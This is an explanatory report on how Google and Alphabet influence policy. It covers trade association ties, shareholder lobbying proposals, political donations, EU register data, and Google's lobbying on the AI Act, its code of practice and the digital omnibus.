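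Trade associations can also take positions that conflict with Google's stated views. The 2024 shareholder proposal gave climate policy as an example. Alphabet says it wants action on climate change, but according to the proposal, the Business Roundtable fought the Inflation Reduction Act, the main US climate law of 2022. This is good evidence that Google does not control the Business Roundtable, which has many other powerful members. It also reflects poorly on Google, because the company kept supporting a group that worked against its declared position.

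The best AI bill for repeating this test is probably the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas, which YouTube has endorsed. A letter or testimony against it from an association that Google supports would show a real disagreement between the two. Most other AI bills are unsuitable because Google has taken no public position on them.

In 2017 the think tank New America, which is on the 2025 list, parted with its Open Markets team after the team's leader, Barry Lynn, praised a European antitrust fine against Google. The New York Times reported that Eric Schmidt, then Alphabet's executive chairman, had expressed his displeasure. New America and Google both denied that Google's money was the reason for the split. The case is a reason not to take statements of independence entirely on trust, though it doesn't prove that Google ordered anything.

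Claimed ties deserve more suspicion the more intermediaries they involve. The 2024 proposal says that Alphabet, which is not a member of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), "is represented by" the US Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, which sit on one of ALEC's advisory councils. The link is worth knowing about because ALEC drafts model bills for state legislators. But "represented" suggests that the two groups speak for Alphabet there, and the proposal gives no evidence that they do.

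### What shareholders asked for

Some Alphabet investors have tried to get the missing amounts. The 2024 proposal, from United Church Funds and the Missionary Oblates of Mary Immaculate, asked for a yearly report on lobbying at every level of government. The report would have listed the amount and recipient of each payment used for lobbying, including payments to trade associations.

The board opposed it, replying that Google's website already contained "much of the information requested", that directors and senior managers oversaw this work, and that Alphabet had been in the top category of the CPA-Zicklin Index, a rating of companies' political disclosure, for five years in a row.

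This is a weak answer to the shareholders' central request, because the website lists the groups but not what Google paid them. The rating doesn't help much either. PRI's *Lobbying report at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* records a comment on an earlier version of the proposal, in which the investment firm Anima Sgr noted that the index, by its own description, does not cover lobbying disclosures.

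Anima also found a gap in a policy that the board cited. Google forbids associations from using its money for "political expenditures". It sends them a letter saying so with every payment and reserves the right to stop paying if they break the rule. But Google doesn't say whether lobbying counts as a political expenditure. If the term covers only elections, an association can spend all of Google's money on lobbying against an AI bill without breaking the rule. Even for elections, the ban may achieve little, because an association can use Google's dues for rent and salaries and spend another member's money on campaigns.

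The proposals failed by wide margins:

| Annual meeting | Proposal | Votes in favour | Estimate without Class B shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Report on lobbying and payments | 17.9% | not estimated |
| 2024 | Report on lobbying and payments | 15.4% | about 46% |
| 2025 | Report on whether lobbying matches child safety policies | 5.3% | about 16% |
| 2026 | No lobbying proposal | – | – |

The percentages exclude abstentions. The 2023 figure comes from PRI. Its page does not state the year, but the spending figures in the proposal point to the 2023 meeting. The other two come from the vote counts in Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024) and *Form 8-K* (2025).

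The last column matters because Alphabet's Class B shares, which insiders hold, carry ten votes each, while its ordinary Class A shares carry one. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells filings data, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52.7% of the votes, which is enough to defeat any shareholder proposal.

Alphabet doesn't publish voting results by share class, so outside support has to be estimated. That analysis assumes that every Class B share voted with the board and subtracts those votes, about 8.36 billion in 2026. The estimates in the table apply the 2026 number to the earlier meetings. Holders can convert Class B shares into Class A, so there were probably more Class B shares in 2024, and outside support that year may have been closer to half.

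So the founders' votes turned a close contest into a heavy defeat in 2024. In 2025 the proposal would have failed without their votes, because most outside investors seem to have opposed it too. But PRI's *Child Safety Lobbying Report at Google Inc. (Alphabet, Inc.)* shows that the 2025 proposal was about whether Alphabet's lobbying, including through trade associations, was consistent with its child safety policies. Because the two requests were different, the drop from 15.4% to 5.3% doesn't show that interest in what Google pays associations fell.

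Securities rules may explain why the broader proposal disappeared. A company can leave out a proposal that shareholders have voted on at least three times in five years if the latest vote was below 25%. A separate 2025 request to "cease CEI participation" referred to the Corporate Equality Index, a rating of workplace policies on gay and transgender employees, not the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank on Google's list.

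### Donations to political committees

Google's clearest donation to a political committee in this period was in California, where legislators have passed some of the most important state AI laws. Google and Meta each gave $5 million to a committee called California Leads, according to an analysis by the news organisation CalMatters that Route Fifty (2026) carried in March.

The money was part of a much larger effort. CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) found that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups spending on California's legislative races. After the election, *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026) put spending by Silicon Valley companies and investors at $50 million or more and reported that it had helped elect nine business-backed Democrats.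 Both figures include money from sources other than Google, and companies had reasons besides AI policy to care about these races, including data centres.

Someone who relies on Google's Transparency page could easily miss the donation. As of February 2026, Google stated there that it had never used corporate money for "independent expenditures", which are payments for campaigning that a candidate does not control. That can be literally true even after a $5 million donation, because the committee, not Google, would be doing any such spending. Google also states on the page that it gives corporate money to state candidates and committees, and it links to a list of these contributions that it updates quarterly. Readers can check that list against California's campaign finance database.

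At the federal level, the best-known AI committee is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It had more than $51 million in April 2026 after the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Google does not appear to be a donor. Searching for "Google" and "Alphabet" in the super PAC's reports to the Federal Election Commission, which list its contributors, would confirm this. Issue One's statement that "tech titans" put more than $190 million into super PACs for the 2026 elections doesn't break the sum down by donor, so it doesn't show whether Google contributed.

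Google also has its own federal political action committee, NetPAC, which donates employees' personal money, not the company's. In 2025 it began giving to some state candidates and committees. Its board of Google employees considers candidates' policy positions, but also whether they hold a leadership post or represent a place where Google has offices. So if a legislator who received NetPAC money later votes against an AI bill, that is poor evidence that the donation was about AI.

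## How to check Alphabet's AI lobbying in Brussels

Organisations that lobby the European Union declare their yearly costs, staff and aims in the EU Transparency Register, a public database. Alphabet's entry is under Google Ireland Limited, so that is the name to search for, rather than "Alphabet". Kergueno (2026) explains in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, an analysis for Transparency International EU, that a company may give a subsidiary's location instead of its headquarters. A search for Google's registration number, 03181945560-59, finds the entry regardless of how the company's name is spelled.

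### What the register and meeting logs cover

The entry gives one cost estimate a year, as a band. Google, for example, declared between €4,250,000 and €4,499,999 around 2015. The top band is open-ended, so Meta's entry shows only that it spends €10 million or more.

The entry also gives the number of people who lobby, how much of their time they spend on it, the EU laws they track and the associations the company belongs to. The EU record is better than US reports for checking associations, which US reports don't list, but worse for timing, because it has no quarterly reports to compare.

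Meetings are recorded separately, under rules that differ between the three institutions that make EU law. The European Commission proposes laws. Since December 2024, more than 1,400 of its officials have been allowed to meet only registered lobbyists and have had to publish the meetings and the minutes. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and their assistants must publish meetings too, but may still meet unregistered lobbyists. Just over half of MEPs log organisations under their official names, so a search for one spelling of Google's name will miss some meetings.

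The Council, where national governments negotiate, is the biggest gap in the public record. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, noted that Council diplomats did not have to declare their lobby meetings. Much of what is known about Google's lobbying there comes from freedom of information requests to the Swedish government.

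MacRumors' *Apple Now Spends Over $8 Million Lobbying the EU Annually* (2025) reports that Google had 35 meetings with senior Commission officials in the first half of 2025. Comparing this figure with earlier years would be misleading because much of any increase comes from better logging. The Commission logged more meetings in the 17 months after the new rules began than in the five-year term before them.

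### Google's declared spending

| Date of count | Google's declared yearly costs |
|---|---|
| Around 2015 | €4.25–4.5 million |
| 2021 | more than €5 million |
| October 2025 | €4.5 million |
| May 2026 | €1 million more than a year earlier |

The first figure comes from TruePublica's *Google*, the second from the news article *Big Tech dominates lobbying in Brussels* and the third from AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*. All three figures originally come from the register.

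The latest count is *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), which the German campaign group LobbyControl prepared with Corporate Europe Observatory. It uses register data from 11 May 2026 to add up the lobbying budgets of 173 companies and associations that each declare at least €1 million, apparently excluding 16 entries that looked implausibly high. The 23 technology companies and associations together declare €73 million, more than any other sector and 57.8% more than in 2020.

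The same two groups had published a total of €151 million in October 2025. Their total seven months later was about half as large because they counted differently, not because technology lobbying halved. The October count covered the whole sector, including small spenders, and used the lowest value of each band, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*. Both totals may count some association dues twice, as may Issue One's headline total for the US.

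In October 2025 Google was joint fifth in declared lobbying spending with the chipmaker Qualcomm, behind Meta at €10 million and Microsoft, Apple and Amazon at €7 million each. If the €1 million increase started from €4.5 million, Google now declares around €5.5 million, which is close to its 2021 figure and still less than those four declare. Meta, Amazon and Apple have all more than doubled their Brussels lobbying budgets since 2020, but Google's spending has not really soared.

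At AppleInsider's exchange rate, €4.5 million is $5.24 million, well under half of what Google reported in the US for 2025. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that Google cares less about Brussels. An EU entry covers the last completed financial year, so one filed in 2025 usually describes 2024. It is also a self-assessment that, in LobbyControl's view, too few staff check. It leaves out Google's separate lobbying of national governments, which vote on EU law in the Council. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), Google Germany's entry in the German parliament's register, lists about €1.2 million for 2024.

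### The AI Act: developers or deployers?

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, carry the heaviest duties. General-purpose models, like those behind Gemini and ChatGPT, don't fit this scheme well because they can serve almost any purpose. Lawmakers had to decide whether the duties should fall on the model's developer or, as Google wanted, on the company that puts the model to a risky use.

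The Commission's 2021 proposal left out general-purpose AI. In 2022 the French government, then chairing the Council, proposed some duties for its developers. Google told the Commission that this "completely shifts the burden" to those developers. In a paper of 11 July 2022, which Schyns obtained, Google argued that general-purpose systems are not high-risk in themselves and that several of the Act's rules "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Marian Croak, a Google vice president, had publicly made a similar case that April at a Politico event that Google sponsored and two of the Parliament's negotiators attended.

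Google's argument has some merit because a developer can't foresee every use of its model. Critics reply that small companies building on Google's model can't inspect it, so Google's approach would give the duties to the firms least able to carry them out. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, made this point when it advised its members not to sign an industry letter against the rules.

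That letter came from BSA, a software association that Microsoft founded. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, signed it. The group says its sponsors have no vote and that it forms its positions with its member associations. DigitalEurope, a large technology association, also asked for the duties to go to "the right actor" and for companies to be free to divide them by contract. None of this proves that Google directed these groups, but the question matters less because Google asked for much the same thing in its own paper.

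In December 2022 the Council left the Commission to work out rules for general-purpose AI later. Schyns writes that the lobbying "certainly appears to have had the desired effect", but admits that the Council's secrecy makes this hard to establish. Council minutes from May 2022, before Google's July paper, show that some governments already wanted general-purpose AI left out. The outcome matched Google's request, but the documents don't show that Google caused it.

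ChatGPT then changed the debate, and in June 2023 the Parliament voted for specific duties on "foundation models", large models that others can build on. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) published papers that Google sent to national governments that autumn, during the final negotiations. Google had ten meetings about AI with commissioners or their staff in 2023, the most of any organisation and two fewer than all civil society groups combined.

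These papers are the best evidence of what Google wanted, and the final Act makes it possible to check how much of it Google got:

| Google's position in autumn 2023 | The final Act |
|---|---|
| Regulate only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses | Nearly all general-purpose models carry some duties, whatever their use |
| Reject a separate tier for advanced models | Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
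| Drop the duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Developers must publish a summary of their training content |
| Limit transparency duties to deep fakes | Chatbot providers must also tell users that they are dealing with AI |
| Object to environmental reporting | Developers must document energy use for regulators |

Google lost at least part of the argument on every point. *Byte by byte*, subtitled "How Big Tech undermined the AI Act", came out in November 2023, before the final deal, so it isn't a suitable source on the finished law.

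Corporate Europe Observatory still says that the December 2023 deal "severely watered down" the duties. The claim is more defensible if the deal is compared with what negotiators had discussed rather than with what Google requested. In October 2023, negotiators were considering regular checks by independent auditors for the most advanced models. The final Act doesn't require such audits and leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code.

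France, Germany and Italy also opposed binding rules for foundation models late in the talks. France had hopes for its own developer, Mistral AI, and Germany for Aleph Alpha, so both governments had reasons to resist the rules without prompting from Google.

### The code of practice

The voluntary code explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it in 2024 and 2025 with comments from nearly 400 organisations. In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers.

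Google was right by headcount. But *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that developers had their own workshops with the experts leading the drafting. Civil society groups got one such workshop, after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. In the larger meetings, participants could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions in advance for others to vote on.

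The investigation also obtained papers that Google and Microsoft sent to national governments. Both companies used identical wording to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" be moved from the list of risks that developers must assess to an optional list. The third draft made this change. On copyright, Google and Microsoft objected that the drafts would make them prove their compliance. An earlier draft had called for developers to check the copyright status of datasets they got from others, but the third called only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

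This is stronger evidence of influence than anything from the AI Act negotiations, because a specific request came before a specific change. The identical wording also suggests coordination, though both companies could have copied an association's text. The papers can't show how much of the change was due to Google, because Meta was threatening not to sign, the US government was also objecting, and the Commission had promised that the code would add no "extra burden". Notes from the drafting experts on why they moved discrimination would best settle this.

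The final code of July 2025 kept discrimination off the list of risks that every signatory must assess, and it dropped the check on other people's datasets. Meta refused to sign, but Google announced on 30 July that it would. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025), Google supported the aim of giving Europeans access to secure, high-quality AI tools, and said that AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to Europe's economy by 2034. But it warned that the code could slow AI development in Europe by departing from copyright law, delaying approvals and exposing trade secrets.

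A civil society participant had predicted that the drafters would give companies just "enough to get them to sign". Google's decision to sign fits that prediction. A simpler possible explanation is that the Act's duties were about to bind Google anyway and signing was the easiest way to show compliance.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) lists the AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's main data protection law), the rules on cookies and the Data Act. Lawmakers then handled the AI and data parts separately, so a claim about "the omnibus" is ambiguous unless it specifies the part.

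The AI part is now law. The Commission proposed delaying the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and for AI built into regulated products such as machinery from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest. The adopted version sets December 2027 and August 2028 as fixed dates. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

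The clearest request for a delay came through CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of a trade association that Google supports. In June 2025 it publicly asked EU leaders to pause the AI Act. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission was still saying in October that it was not considering a pause. The Commission proposed the delay a few weeks later.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the package with industry demands. LobbyControl says the package "closely mirrors" the demands of CCIA and DOT Europe, another association of internet companies. It also found that 114 of the 138 participants in the Commission's preparatory workshops were companies and only nine were civil society organisations. Access was lopsided, but a match between demands and a proposal is weak evidence of influence when so many others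 made the same demands. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards companies needed to comply were late.

The omnibus delay also did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which were Google's main target. Google had fought these duties since 2022, and they took effect in August 2025.

The data part, still under negotiation in late 2026, may matter more to Google because it would make training AI on personal data easier. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, writes that Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of the year, tried to remove some of the Commission's most contested ideas. Ireland took over in July and restored many of them, with German support. The governments agreed their position on 21 October. In mid-November, netzpolitik.org's collection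 of articles, *Digitaler Omnibus*, still described the data protection changes as planned.

Shortly before that agreement, Google hosted a reception in Brussels for the Irish presidency, with policymakers and diplomats among the guests. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) quotes critics who doubt that Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, can be an honest broker. The reception is evidence of Google's access to policymakers, but it doesn't show what Google asked for. The most revealing document in Duffy's account doesn't show this either, because it is an email from a Meta lobbyist to a Danish official.

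The Irish government's website may be a better source, as it published organisations' submissions ahead of the presidency in alphabetical batches. LobbyControl found Meta's submission there, which called for a "complete overhaul" of EU digital rules. The batch that includes G would show whether Google sent one. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* page on the omnibus allegations has companies' replies to the campaigners.

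So far, industry has called the package too slow and digital rights groups have said it goes too far, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*.

### Pressure from Washington

Google also lobbies the US Congress about European law. Its report for the second quarter of 2026 lists "DMA/DSA" under the trade code (TRD). These are the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors, and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other online harms. The AI Act does not appear there.

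Trade pressure may already have helped Google on competition law. LobbyControl writes that in March 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, postponed a €1 billion fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. It also says the Commission opened a "dialogue" with the Trump administration about how the Commission applies its technology rules, in exchange for lower tariffs. The Commission has confirmed that the dialogue exists, so its existence is more certain than LobbyControl's account of its purpose.

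The US government has also pressed the EU on AI rules. In September 2022 it told the Council in an informal paper that risk-management duties for all general-purpose AI would be "technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". Google had used very similar words two months earlier. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter against the code of practice in April 2025. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the letter also pushed for a pause in applying the AI Act.

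The link to tariffs is weaker for AI. In February 2025, Trump threatened tariffs over foreign taxes and fines on American technology companies. The AI Act allows large fines, so the threat could extend to it. But in their August 2025 joint statement on trade, the EU and US referred to "unjustified digital trade barriers" without naming the Act. The statement's main AI item is a European plan to buy American chips.

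Google asked for Washington's help in general terms. In its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, it urged the government to oppose disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets, and TechCrunch reported that it criticised the kind of rules the EU was considering for being too broad. That makes Google's wishes fairly clear, but it isn't a request for tariffs. Readers can look for one in the public comments that the US Trade Representative collects for its yearly report on foreign trade barriers, where CCIA regularly files.
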